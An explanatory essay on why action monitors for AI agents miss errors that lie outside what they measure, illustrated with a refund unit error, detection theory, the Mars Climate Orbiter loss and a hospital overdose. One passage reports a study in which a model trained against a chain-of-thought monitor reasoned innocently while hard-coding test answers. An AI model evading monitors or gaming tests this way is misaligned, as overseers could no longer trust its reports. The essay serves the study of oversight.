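# When an AI Action Monitor Measures a Different Quantity from the One Where Errors Occur

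## What an action monitor measures, and when an error cannot show in it

An action monitor is a person, rule or model that checks what an AI agent does or is about to do, and can block or flag it. An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools as well as producing text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as rapidly becoming more powerful and common while incidents increase. A monitor can work exactly as designed and still let a harmful action through, because the error may occur in a quantity the monitor doesn't measure.

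Agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests to a program that contain a tool name and arguments such as an amount or a file path. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to tools, a server publishes each tool's name, description and schema. The schema formally lists the parameters the tool expects. The model chooses a tool and fills in the arguments. The server must validate the arguments before running the tool, and the standard recommends that a human always be able to deny a call.

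Suppose a shop's agent issues refunds through the payment company Stripe. Stripe's *Create a refund* documentation requires the amount to be a whole number in the currency's smallest unit. For US dollars that is the cent, so a $40 refund has the amount 4000. The shop's order records also hold prices in cents. The agent looks up a returned jacket, finds 4000, mistakes the figure for dollars and multiplies it by 100 to get cents. It sends 400,000, and the customer receives $4,000 instead of $40.

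Several monitors could block the refund. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the guide to the company's tool server for agents, lists refunds among the operations that need human confirmation, and advises users to turn on tool approval to review calls before they run. The shop might also add a rule that blocks any refund above $10,000. That rule is a small specification, a statement of what an action must satisfy, and the $4,000 refund satisfies it.

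*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally defines such a monitor as a function that takes a tool, its arguments and the monitor's current state, and returns "allowed" or "denied" together with a new state. The state is the monitor's memory of earlier calls. Other monitors read the trajectory, the record of an agent's run, including its instructions, tool calls, tool results and messages. The watchdog in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses what the agent wrote, how confident the model was in each word or word fragment, which tools the agent called, what they returned and how long everything took.

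The monitored quantity is whatever the monitor's decision depends on. The error quantity is the one that would show the failure. In the jacket example, the error quantity is the number of dollars paid beyond what the shop owed. It shows in the environment state, which consists of the files, records, accounts and settings after the agent has acted. The request itself has no field for it, so designers often check a proxy, a quantity that usually moves together with the one that matters. For example, the size of a refund is a proxy for a mistaken refund.

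### The condition for detecting an error

A situation s consists of the tool call and everything that makes it right or wrong, including what the shop owes. The information the monitor receives about that situation is m(s). Any rule the monitor applies can depend on s only through m(s).

A second customer returns a camera that cost $4,000, and the agent correctly sends 400,000. If the monitor receives only the tool name, the currency and the amount, then m is the same for the jacket and camera refunds, and so is the monitor's decision. If it allows both, it misses the jacket error (a miss, or false negative, is a wrong action that the monitor allows). If it blocks both, it raises a false alarm, or false positive, on the camera refund. Deciding at random does not avoid this tradeoff. A rule that blocks calls with this value of m with probability p misses the jacket error with probability 1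 − p and wrongly blocks the camera refund with probability p, and these always add up to 1.

Conversely, if no faulty situation produces the same view as a sound one, a monitor could in principle avoid all errors by blocking exactly the views that faulty situations produce. That rule may be hard to find.

Engineers who build fault detectors for machines have proved the same result for systems that run over time. Cimatti, Pecheur and Cavada (2003), in *Formal Verification of Diagnosability via Symbolic Model Checking*, define a "critical pair" as two runs of a machine with identical commands and sensor readings that end in conditions the operators need to tell apart. They prove that a diagnosis system can always tell the conditions apart if and only if no critical pair exists. In their example, one valve opens a second valve, which feeds an engine. If the second valve is stuck closed, its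 sensor readings match those of a healthy closed valve until someone operates the first. Commanding the first valve to open distinguishes the two cases, so an observer can sometimes gain information by acting.

Cimatti and colleagues also turned the theorem into a design test. They make two copies of a model of the machine, require the copies to have identical inputs and outputs, and have a program search for a state in which one copy has the fault and the other does not. The search took seconds for large models of space transportation systems. A designer can do a rough version of this test on paper for the refund monitor by taking an ordinary, correct call and asking which mistakes would have produced the same call.

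An error may show in what a monitor observes only after a delay, or never. Bollig (2026) illustrates this with four toy systems in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes on checking programs while they run. At each step the observer may see the signals p and r, but never the error. In one system the observer sees p forever whether or not an error has happened, so no detector can work. In another, r appears two steps after every error and never otherwise, so detection is certain but late. In a third, r always comes eventually, but the wait has no upper limit. Bollig proves that a detector can flag every error within a fixed number of steps, without false alarms, exactly when no faulty run still looks like a fault-free one that many steps after the error. The shop's accountant may well find the missing $3,960 at the end of the month, but by then the customer has the money, and a monitor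 meant to block the refund has failed.

### What a better model can add

Replacing the size limit with a capable language model changes the rule but not m, so whether it helps depends on what m contains. If the monitor receives the whole conversation, in which the customer asks for $40 back, a good model can compare that figure with the 400,000 in the call, while a weak one may fail to. If the monitor receives only the amount, neither model can make the comparison.

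Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, separate these two limits mathematically. They study monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, and try to predict some attribute of the final output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. A real monitor falls short of an ideal one because it may misjudge what output the reasoning will lead to, or whether that output has the attribute. Greater capability can reduce both errors, but even an ideal monitor's gain in accuracy over one that reads only the prompt cannot exceed √(2I), where I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the attribute, given the prompt. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If I is zero, no monitor can gain accuracy by reading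 the reasoning, however capable it is.

A simple check that measures the right quantity can catch an error that a language model would miss. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes an agent that joins two data tables wrongly, so that every row of one pairs with every row of the other. The result is a valid table with plausible column names. The paper argues that no language model examining its own output would flag the error, whereas a rule that counts rows catches it immediately. The claim about models is probably too strong, since a model that also received the row counts might well notice the error, but the rule's advantage does come from the count.

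Stripe's refund function has a check with the same advantage. It returns an error when a refund exceeds what remains on the original payment. The check works because it compares the request with a number from outside it, the balance of the payment. If the jacket was the customer's only purchase, the call fails because 400,000 cents is far more than the 4,000 available. If the jacket was part of a $5,000 order, however, a $4,000 refund fits within the balance and goes through, so the extra measurement removes only some of the critical pairs.

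### When the view is only correlated with the error

Most monitored quantities are neither perfect nor useless. Faulty and sound actions produce overlapping ranges of readings, and the overlap limits any rule.

Suppose the correct refunds run from $1 to $10,000 and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a quarter lie between $1 and $10, a quarter between $10 and $100, and so on. An error multiplies the amount by 100. The monitor checks only the amount and blocks anything above $10,000. It therefore catches an inflated refund only if the correct amount was above $100, which is true of half the refunds. It passes the other half because their inflated amounts, between $100 and $10,000, are within the range of correct refunds.

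Moving the limit does not repair this:

| Limit | Errors blocked | Sound refunds blocked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 25% | 0% | 25 points |
| $10,000 | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| $1,000 | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| $100 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| $10 | 100% | 75% | 25 points |

In the refund example, no rule based on the amount can raise the difference above 50 points, because the total variation distance between the amounts for faulty and sound actions is one half. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. A monitor's rule blocks a set of readings, and that set is one such event. Its probability among faulty actions is the share of errors caught, and its probability among sound actions is the false alarm rate. The share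 of errors caught can therefore exceed the false alarm rate by at most the total variation distance. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) states this standard result for attacks on private data.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan and colleagues, 2023) derives a related bound that covers all thresholds. As a threshold moves, the share of errors caught and the share of false alarms trace out a curve. The area under it is a common score for detectors, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. If V is the total variation distance, the area cannot exceed 1/2 + V − V²/2. The paper is about telling machine text from human text, but the theorem holds for any two distributions. For the refunds, V = 0.5 gives a ceiling of 0.875, which a simple size limit already reaches. Practical uses often require more than this distance allows. For example, catching 90%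 of cases with 1% false alarms requires a distance of at least 0.89.

The $10,000 limit performs better when measured by excess dollars stopped than by number of errors caught. The errors it misses are small, with an average excess of about $2,100, and it stops about 99% of all excess dollars. A shop that wants protection from ruin has good reason to set such a limit, but it cannot treat the absence of alarms as evidence that refunds are correct.

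When faulty refunds are rare, a lower limit stops more sound refunds for each faulty one it catches. If 100 refunds in 100,000 are faulty, lowering the limit to $1,000 catches 75 of them and stops 24,975 sound ones. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, met the same difficulty with agents that stop before a task is done, raise no error and answer fluently. Failing runs tend to be longer, so a monitor can detect some failures from length alone. When failures are rare, though, few of the runs it flags have failed, and Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace it.

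Repeated observation can help if the fault is persistent. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) prove that if two distributions differ at all, enough samples make reliable detection possible. An agent that inflates every refund by 100 may have a one-in-two chance of staying under $10,000 each time, but it has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so ten times in a row. Repeated observation doesn't help if the error happens only once, or if faulty and sound actions produce exactly the same distribution of readings.

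### How the information gets lost

Processing a measurement cannot add information to it. *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (2012) states the data-processing inequality, under which no function, even a randomized one, can increase the total variation distance between two distributions. Van Rooyen (2026) states in *Beyond Blackwell* that adding noise to an observation cannot lower the smallest average loss a decision maker can achieve, whatever loss they assign to a miss or a false alarm.

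A known one-to-one conversion loses no information. If the monitor converts cents to dollars, it can convert them back, so applying the inequality in both directions shows that the distance is unchanged. A limit of 1,000,000 cents blocks the same refunds as a limit of $10,000. The logarithmic scale in the worked example is also one-to-one, but rounding to the nearest thousand dollars is not, because the $40 refund and a $400 refund both round to $0.

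A monitor can misread an amount when the unit varies and nobody records it. *Create Refund*, from the subscription analytics company Baremetrics, describes a function in which a refund of 100 US dollars has the amount 10,000. The function uses no smaller unit for the Japanese yen, so the same 10,000 means 10,000 yen. A monitor that reads only the integer cannot tell these apart. A currency code usually resolves the ambiguity, but Baremetrics warns that the Hungarian forint is sometimes treated as having two decimal places, while its own service gives it none. In the jacket example, the agent had lost the unit of the figure in the order record before it called Stripe, and the call itself had a correct currency code and a correctly formed amount. To notice the error, a monitor would have to read the order record and know its unit.

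A monitor can also miss an error when it checks only individual actions or only an overall total. Stripe allows several partial refunds on one payment. If a shop blocks only single refunds above $500, an agent stuck in a loop can send twenty refunds of $450 on a large order, $9,000 in all, and every call will pass. A monitor that keeps state can detect this by tracking the total refunded to each customer. A total across all customers can still hide an error. In a shop that refunds $200,000 a day, paying one customer $4,000 instead of $40 barely changes the daily total.

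Sometimes the monitor observes a different object from the one that contains the error. The agent may mistakenly tell the customer that a $40 refund is on its way when its tool call specifies 400,000. A monitor that reads only the messages will miss the error, however closely it reads them, because the false sentence looks ordinary. Chain-of-thought monitors face this problem by design, since they read the reasoning to judge the output. Anwar and colleagues prove that reasoning can carry information about the output without helping to detect the attribute being monitored. For instance, reasoning that reveals how long a program will be need not reveal whether the program cheats.

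### Other ways for a monitor to fail

Monitors can also fail for reasons unrelated to a missing quantity, and those failures need different remedies. A useful test is whether another rule would have done better with the same inputs.

If a threshold is badly set, a different one would catch more errors. The $100,000 limit in the table catches a quarter of the errors, and the $10,000 limit catches half with no more false alarms. The evidence was in the amounts, but the limit was set too high. An ignored alarm is a different problem, because the monitor did flag the action and a person or program let it proceed. Stripe's confirmation step can fail in this way if a clerk approves every refund without reading it. It can also fail with an attentive clerk, if the screen shows an amount of 400,000 and nothing about the jacket.

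Deliberate evasion means that the agent, or somebody controlling it, shapes the action so that the monitor's reading looks sound. Anwar and colleagues produced an example by training a small language model on programming tasks with two visible tests and a third, hidden test. They rewarded the model both for passing the visible tests and for reasoning in which a monitor found no cheating. In one task, removing nested items from a list of values, the model's reasoning described a proper general method, but its program returned stored answers to the two visible tests. The monitor read only the reasoning and found nothing wrong. An accidental error looks the same to the monitor as a sound action only by chance. Training against a monitor rewards a model for finding bad actions that look sound, so a gap that rarely matters for accidental errors can become the usual way to evade the monitor.

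These failures also make one another worse. Suppose the shop lowers its limit to $100 and sends every refund above it to a clerk for approval. The clerk receives all the inflated refunds and half of the sound ones, and after weeks of approving correct refunds may well stop checking. When the $4,000 goes out, the record will show an alarm and a careless approval, but a more diligent clerk with the same screen still couldn't tell the jacket from the camera.

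## Mars Climate Orbiter: thruster data in the wrong unit

NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program wrote a number in one unit and another read it in a different one, the same kind of mistake as in the refund example. The spacecraft was meant to study Martian weather and relay radio signals for Mars Polar Lander, which was due to land that December. On September 23 it flew too low over Mars while firing its engine to enter orbit, and nobody heard from it again. The Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* put its cost at $125 million.

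NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a unit error in ground software. The error lasted through software development, nine months of flight and a series of altitude estimates. Navigators noticed its effects five months before the spacecraft reached Mars, but nobody found the cause in time.

### What the thrusters did

The orbiter controlled the direction it faced with reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels. Sunlight pushes slightly on any spacecraft, and because this one's solar array was asymmetrical, the push also tended to turn it. The wheels absorbed the turning by changing speed. The wheels had a maximum speed, so the craft occasionally fired small thrusters to let them slow down, a procedure called angular momentum desaturation. Each firing also changed the craft's velocity slightly. The navigators at the Jet Propulsion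 Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission for NASA, had to account for these changes to know where the craft was going.

The navigators expected few thruster firings. Mars Global Surveyor, an orbiter the same team was already flying, had symmetrical solar arrays and needed fewer firings. Engineers had planned to flip the new craft 180 degrees each day so that the effects of sunlight would cancel out. They later judged the flips unnecessary and dropped them without telling the navigators. As a result, the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, and each firing added to the error.

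After each firing, the craft sent data to Earth, where a program called SM_FORCES ("small forces") processed them into a file for the navigators. The file's crucial entry was the impulse bit, the impulse a thruster delivers in one pulse. Impulse is force multiplied by time, and dividing the total impulse by the craft's mass gives its change in velocity.

The file's interface specification required the impulse in newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES, software from the contractor Lockheed Martin Astronautics, wrote it in pound-force seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the impulse from each thruster firing by that factor. The orbiter's onboard computer made the same calculation in the correct unit.

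### What checks of the file and the software could find

*Angular Momentum Desaturation File* (Ekelund, 1996) specifies the version of this file for Mars Global Surveyor. One line of the sample file records that a thruster fired 31 pulses of 0.10 seconds each, with an impulse bit of 0.44000. The specification gives the unit as newton-seconds, but the file contains only the number. In pound-force seconds the entry would be 0.09892, which fits the same eight-character field with the same five decimal places. A format check could not distinguish the two entries, because the labels, column positions and number format it checks are the same in both. The specification lists "None" under its heading for features that detect failures.

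On a craft with the orbiter's launch mass of 629 kilograms, those 31 pulses would change the velocity by about 22 millimeters per second. With the entry in the wrong unit, the navigation software would compute a change of about 5 millimeters per second.

A check for plausible values might not have caught the error either. Dividing the impulse bit by the pulse length gives a thruster's average force. In Ekelund's sample, this is 4.4 newtons for eight of the thrusters and 0.88 newtons for the other four. If the file were in pound-force seconds, the eight stronger thrusters would appear to produce 0.99 newtons, a believable figure for a small thruster. To catch the mistake, the check would need each thruster's rated force, which the file does not contain.

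For the first four months of Mars Climate Orbiter's flight, the navigators could not use the thruster data files because they had format errors and incorrect specifications for the spacecraft's orientation data. Instead, the contractor e-mailed the navigators when a desaturation was happening, and they estimated its effect themselves. By April 1999 the files had the correct format but still used the wrong unit. The navigators had also lost four months in which they could have compared the files with the spacecraft's actual motion.

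A software test could have measured the right quantity. The tester would feed SM_FORCES a firing of known size, calculate the impulse in newton-seconds separately, and compare the result with the software's output. The two numbers would differ by a factor of 4.45. The calculation has to be independent, because if the tester takes the expected answer from the same thruster figures in pounds, the numbers will match.

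The NASA board found that the developers had not used the specification properly when writing or testing the program. Nobody appeared to have run an end-to-end test, which would have traced a thruster firing from the spacecraft's data to the navigators' results. The board's second report, NASA (2000), adds that tests of the module and later of the navigation algorithms missed the error "though there was evidence of the anomaly." Nobody had classified the program as mission-critical, so it was reviewed less closely.

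### Why radio tracking showed so little of the error

The navigators could also track the craft by radio, which did not depend on the file. The frequency of a radio signal rises when its source approaches and falls when it recedes. This Doppler shift gives the craft's speed along the line of sight, the straight line between Earth and the craft. Motion across that line causes almost no shift. Navigators compare the observed shift with the predicted one, and the difference, called a residual, can reveal an error in the prediction.

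Most of the thrust in these firings was across the line of sight. Suppose that one firing changes the craft's velocity by 1 millimeter per second along the line and 10 across it. With the unit error, the comparison looks like this:

| Velocity change (mm/s) | Along the line | Across the line |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Computed from the file | 0.22 | 2.25 |
| Error | 0.78 | 7.75 |

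Doppler tracking measures only the quantity in the first column. The navigators find a residual of 0.78 millimeters per second, about a tenth of the full error. If the craft moved in a straight line and nobody corrected its course, the sideways error from this one firing would grow to about 67 kilometers in 100 days.

Now suppose the file is right about the sideways motion, and the craft gained only 2.25 millimeters per second across the line. It still gained 1 millimeter per second along the line, because the navigators had slightly misjudged the push of sunlight. The file and the Doppler reading are the same as before, but the craft is drifting toward trouble in only one of the two situations. For anyone who has only those two pieces of information about a single firing, the situations form a critical pair in the sense of Cimatti and colleagues.

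Repeated firings make a misjudged push from sunlight a less likely explanation. A unit error multiplies every velocity change by the same factor, so the observed change along the line of sight would consistently be about 4.45 times the computed one. An error in the sunlight estimate would not be expected to keep that ratio. Noise and other small forces blur this pattern in real tracking data, but according to the NASA board, an error along the line of sight was still detectable, and the team did not fully understand its significance.

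The main part of the thrust was also perpendicular to the craft's flight path. This made the hidden component especially dangerous, because it lowered the craft's closest approach to Mars.

A much better comparison was available, because the orbiter routinely calculated the velocity change from each desaturation in the correct unit and sent the result to Earth. The navigators did not know this until long after launch. The board concluded that comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the problem. Comparing them with the ground file would have been even simpler, because the two sets of figures would have differed by the same factor in every direction, regardless of Earth's position. This would have revealed the wrong unit, though not whether the thrusters were performing as their manufacturer expected, since both calculations relied on the manufacturer's figures.

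### The altitude estimates before arrival

On September 15 the craft carried out its last planned course correction, which was meant to bring it within 226 kilometers of the surface on its first pass. The estimates then fell:

| Basis | Altitude at closest approach |
|---|---|
| Plan for the September 15 correction | 226 km |
| Estimates during the following week | 150–170 km |
| Estimate about an hour before the engine firing | as low as 110 km |
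| Lowest altitude the craft could survive | 80 km |
| Calculation after the loss, with corrected units | 57 km |

The later estimates were better because Mars's gravity was by then pulling strongly on the craft. The pull depends on the craft's distance from the planet, and its effect on the craft's speed shows in the tracking data. Even so, the last estimate was 53 kilometers too high.

A rule that compared the estimated altitude of 110 kilometers with the survival limit of 80 would have allowed the maneuver. The 30-kilometer margin was enough only if the estimate was accurate to within 30 kilometers, and there was good reason to doubt that. The estimate had already fallen at least 56 kilometers below the planned altitude, and then at least 40 more. The NASA board criticized the team for inadequate statistical analysis of how far the true path might lie from the estimated one. A better rule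 would have compared the survival limit with the lowest altitude consistent with the data.

The navigators had another sign that the estimate was unreliable. They calculated the path from Doppler data alone, from range data (the distance to the craft) alone, and from both together. The Doppler-only solutions consistently put the craft closer to Mars than the others did, and nobody resolved the disagreement.

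The team could still have raised the orbit with an emergency maneuver called trajectory correction maneuver 5. They discussed it shortly before the engine firing but did not carry it out. Nobody had completed the analysis, tests and procedures it required, and the team had not agreed on criteria for using it. The commands already running on the craft left no time to send the new maneuver, perform it and check the result. A change of orbit might also have delayed the orbiter past the date when Mars Polar Lander needed it as a relay. Neither the navigators nor the spacecraft operators fully understood how badly they needed the maneuver.

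The engine started on time. About four minutes later the signal disappeared, 49 seconds before the craft was due to pass behind Mars. On September 27 the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies in the velocity figures, and the factor of 4.45 was discovered two days later.

### The warnings and how the project handled them

The navigators had been concerned since April. Within a week of starting to use the correctly formatted files, they could see that the files underestimated the effect of the desaturations. JPL's formal procedure for such problems was the Incident, Surprise, Anomaly report, which a project had to follow through to a resolution. The team used e-mail instead, and the second NASA report found that nobody had filed a formal report on the anomalies affecting the desaturation software.

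The people best placed to pursue the problem had little time and knew little about the craft. JPL was flying three Mars missions at once, and only the head of the navigation team and one navigator handled this orbiter's navigation before it arrived. The operations navigators had joined shortly before launch, had missed the design reviews and assumed that the craft closely resembled Mars Global Surveyor. The NASA board also found that many people on the project believed that "Orbiting Mars is routine."

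The Space Review blames management more directly, arguing that the root cause was a series of management flaws, including a refusal to respond to the navigators until they could "prove the probe was off course." If managers did set that standard, it suited this error poorly, because the tracking data showed little of the sideways motion that would have supplied the proof. The board divides the responsibility more evenly, saying that the navigators did not communicate their concerns effectively and the spacecraft operators did not understand them. In both accounts, people had evidence that the trajectory model was wrong and the project went ahead without explaining it, so the April anomaly was closer to a case of ignored evidence than of a missing measurement.

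The board nevertheless named the unit error as the one root cause. This is partly because NASA defines a root cause as the first failure in the chain of events that policy, practice or individual care could have controlled. The earliest such mistake therefore counts as the root cause, however many later chances there were to stop it. The board also listed eight contributing causes, including the poor modeling of velocity changes, the unused emergency maneuver, inadequate testing and weak communication. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009) quotes Tom Gavin of JPL, who emphasized these later failures: "The problem here was not the error." Gavin thought the problem was that nobody had examined the system from end to end and found the error.

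### Which recommendations would have changed the measurement

The NASA board's first recommendations were for Mars Polar Lander, then a few weeks from arrival. The board told the project to verify that all parts of the design and operation used consistent units, and to audit all data passing between JPL and Lockheed Martin against the interface specifications. An auditor who follows this advice reads the code to find out what unit a number is in, because the file doesn't include it. Software that tracks units could do some of this checking automatically. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2000) also recommends verifying consistent units on all parameters.

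The board also wanted the lander's team to validate its models of small forces and compare its main navigation results with those of other methods. The second NASA report explains that the orbiter's navigators took a risk by relying entirely on tracking one craft from Earth, because small disturbances could build up unobserved over a long flight. The report recommends developing relative navigation, which locates a craft with respect to another object near the planet. For example, ground stations can track an approaching craft and an orbiter already circling Mars at nearly the same time. If that orbiter's path is well known, the difference between the two sets of readings helps locate the approaching craft relative to Mars. The report also suggests optical tracking, which uses a camera on the craft to photograph Mars against the stars. This measures an angle and can reveal sideways displacement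 that Doppler tracking largely misses.

Extra measurements have drawbacks. The board warned that the new tracking data planned for the lander could add to the uncertainty about its path, and it recommended that an independent team assess the data. On the orbiter, three solutions from two kinds of data had already disagreed, and no one had acted on the disagreement.

Many of the board's other recommendations would have changed what people did with the measurements but not the measurements themselves. The board asked for more navigators, a mission manager, formal anomaly reports and face-to-face meetings between teams. It also asked the lander's team to prepare fully for its own final course correction and set criteria for using it. Finally, it recommended independent reviews of the navigation, which would have had new people examine the same tracking data.

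These changes might have saved the orbiter even without a new kind of measurement. After the loss, the two teams found the unit error within two days of their consultation. By then they had a stronger reason to look, and they had tracking data from the final approach, but the faulty files and the correct figures from the craft had been on the ground for months.

The navigation team corrected the software for Mars Polar Lander in the days after the orbiter's loss. According to NASA, the lander reached Mars on the correct trajectory, then crashed because of an unrelated software problem during its descent.

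## A hospital overdose: later checks compared the pills with the faulty order

In 2013 a nurse at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ tablets of the antibiotic Septra when he should have had one. A doctor had typed the right number, 160, into a field set to the wrong unit. Software warned about the dose, but staff dismissed the warnings. Later checks could not expose the mistake because they compared the tablets with the doctor's order, which was itself wrong.

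The boy had NEMO deficiency syndrome, a rare genetic disease that causes repeated infections and bowel problems, and had come to UCSF's children's hospital for a routine colonoscopy. According to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016), staff discovered the error only when he complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt numb all over. He then had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived. Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, traced the error from the order to the bedside in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

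### How one tablet became 38½

Doctors often calculate a child's dose from body weight, so the ordering screen let them enter either a total dose in milligrams or a dose in milligrams per kilogram (mg/kg), which the software multiplied by the patient's weight. The first order for the boy's Septra was in mg/kg. A pharmacist then asked the doctor to change it to a dose of 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. Doses calculated from weight rarely come to a whole number of tablets. At 5 mg/kg, for example, a boy of his size would need about 193 mg, or 1.2 tablets.

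Salber (2015), in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, explains that the field kept whichever unit the doctor had last used. The doctor typed 160, meaning milligrams, and the software recorded 160 mg/kg. At that rate each kilogram of body weight calls for one 160 mg tablet, so the tablet count implies that the boy weighed about 38.5 kilograms:

160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg

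6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

Treating a total dose as a dose per kilogram multiplies it by the patient's weight in kilograms, so the dose would be 8 times too large for an 8-kilogram infant and 70 times too large for a 70-kilogram adult. The unit error on Mars Climate Orbiter, by contrast, had a constant factor of 4.45.

The pharmacist had asked for 160 and the new order contained 160, so anyone who looked only at the number would have found nothing wrong. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) reports a talk in which Wachter said that the staff saw what they expected to see. He also pointed out that a handwritten order would have given the drug, the number of pills and how often to take them. A doctor who has to write the number of pills is unlikely to write 38½ by accident.

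### What each check compared

The order passed through several checks on its way to the boy:

| Check | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dose alerts | The ordered dose with a limit | Warnings, which staff overrode |
| Pharmacist's approval | The order with the dose the pharmacist expected | Approved |
| Dispensing robot | The tablets with the order | Match |
| Nurse's own judgment | The number of tablets with an ordinary dose | Doubt |
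| Bedside barcode scan | The tablets with the order | Match |

The dose alerts measured the right quantity. Software needs a limit from outside the order to flag a dose as excessive, and 38 times the correct dose is far beyond any sensible limit. The overlap that weakened the refund monitor hardly existed here, because no ordinary single dose of Septra comes near 38 tablets.

The pharmacist could also have compared the order with a safe dose, and had the knowledge to do so and a warning to prompt it. Instead, the pharmacist seems to have checked that the doctor had made the requested change. That check was reasonable, but it depended on reading the unit as well as the number.

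UCSF used a robot to fill orders accurately. It took tablets from the shelves, sealed them in bar-coded packages and bound the packages together for delivery. KQED's *Robots Are Now Handling Pills* describes counting pills as a perfect job for a robot, better done by machine than by trained pharmacists. A hospital pharmacist told Wachter, in a passage Nicholas Carr quotes on his blog Rough Type, that the hospital had stopped having a pharmacist check the robot's work because the robot was so accurate. In this case too, the robot packed exactly what the faulty order specified.

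Carr argues that a pharmacist or technician filling the order by hand would almost certainly have noticed the problem. That is plausible, because someone who handles Septra every day knows how many tablets usually go into a dose. But it is less certain than Carr suggests, because the nurse also handled the tablets, noticed how many there were, and still gave them to the boy.

Accounts differ on how many alarms there were. The Hospitalist reports that the system's safeguards flagged the dose each time and that a person decided to keep it. This matches the doctor's and pharmacist's steps, but not the robot's, or the bedside scan as The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) describes it. In that account, the nurse scanned the first package and the result gave the intended dose as 39 pills.

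### A reference that contains the error

The difference between what the boy received and what he should have received has two parts:

tablets given − correct tablets = (tablets given − tablets ordered) + (tablets ordered − correct tablets)

For this dose, the equation is 37.5 = 0 + 37.5. The robot and the scan checked only the first term on the right, which was zero. If a technician had mislaid eight of the tablets, comparing the pills with the order could have revealed the shortage. That comparison could not reveal an error in the order itself, because the order was the standard. If somebody had put the correct single tablet in the nurse's bin, the same comparison would have shown 37½ tablets missing.

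Such checks are still useful, because hospitals do give patients the wrong drug or the wrong number of pills, and comparing the package with the order catches those mistakes. But it is dangerous to count these checks as further protection against a bad order.

Wachter described the overdose using the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which every layer of protection has holes and harm occurs when the holes line up. Suppose a hospital has four checks, and each misses one faulty order in ten. If the misses are independent, one faulty order in 10,000 gets past all four. If two of the checks compare the pills only with the order, they miss every faulty order, and one in 100 gets through. If the pharmacist also approves whatever the doctor has approved, because both are expecting the same number, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single check.

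### How the scan weakened the nurse's doubt

The nurse thought the dose seemed large. She considered asking the head nurse, but the head nurse was busy, so she scanned the first package instead. When the result matched the number of pills she had, she wondered whether the boy was in a research program. She unwrapped the pills and gave them to him.

How much a match should reassure a nurse depends on what she believes the scan measures. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the order is wrong. If the scan rejected 99 of every 100 wrong doses and accepted every right one, a match would reduce that chance to about 1%, and going ahead would be fairly reasonable. But a scan that compares the pills with the order produces a match whether or not the order is right, so the chance should stay at 50%. The nurse's doubt was the last check of the order against an ordinary dose, and she overcame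 it partly because of a scan that didn't test whether the ordered dose was right.

Carr also thinks the packaging practically guaranteed that the nurse would reject her own doubts, because the tablets arrived sealed and bar-coded, which made the dose look official. Wachter told The World that people defer to technology "because we've gotten so used to it being righter than we are."

Other circumstances made an innocent explanation easier to accept. Salber notes that the nurse was a float nurse temporarily covering an unfamiliar ward, and that the boy's mother had told him he would probably have to take many pills before the procedure. According to Seegert's report of Wachter's talk, some staff also fear looking incompetent if they question an order. It is therefore impossible to say how much the scan alone influenced the nurse's decision.

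A phone call to the pharmacy might have helped if the nurse had asked how much Septra a boy of that weight should take, because the answer would have come from outside the order. If she had asked only whether the order was really for 38½ tablets, somebody could have read the order back and said yes. Wachter wants hospitals to have a "stop the line" culture, in which anyone who is unsure can halt the process without being punished. Stopping gives staff time to find an independent reference, but they still have to look for one.

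### The warnings that staff dismissed

The overridden dose alerts were a different failure from the blind scan, because the doctor had the evidence on the screen. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people see so many warnings that they stop responding. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient safety network, attributes the overdose largely to colleagues' advice to "just ignore the alerts." Most alerts in ordering systems concern trivial matters, so the advice would have been right most of the time. Primary care clinicians in one Veterans Affairs study received more than 100 alerts a day. Clinicians override the vast majority of warnings in ordering systems, even those about severe harm. A Citigroup trader similarly overrode warnings about a $444 billion basket of shares in 2022. Seegert adds that the UCSF system did not distinguish serious errors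 from minor ones, so a 38-fold overdose could produce the same kind of warning as a small discrepancy.

Overridden alerts still contain useful information. In a study summarized by PSNet, investigators reviewed every antibiotic prescription with an overridden alert. They found that these prescriptions were associated with dosing errors and that many overdoses had reached patients. They then used the results to remove some of the useless alerts.

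### Dose limits and their cost in interruptions

After the overdose, UCSF changed its record system and internal procedures, according to Seegert. The most direct remedy for this kind of error is a maximum dose enforced by the software, which a tired doctor cannot override with a click.

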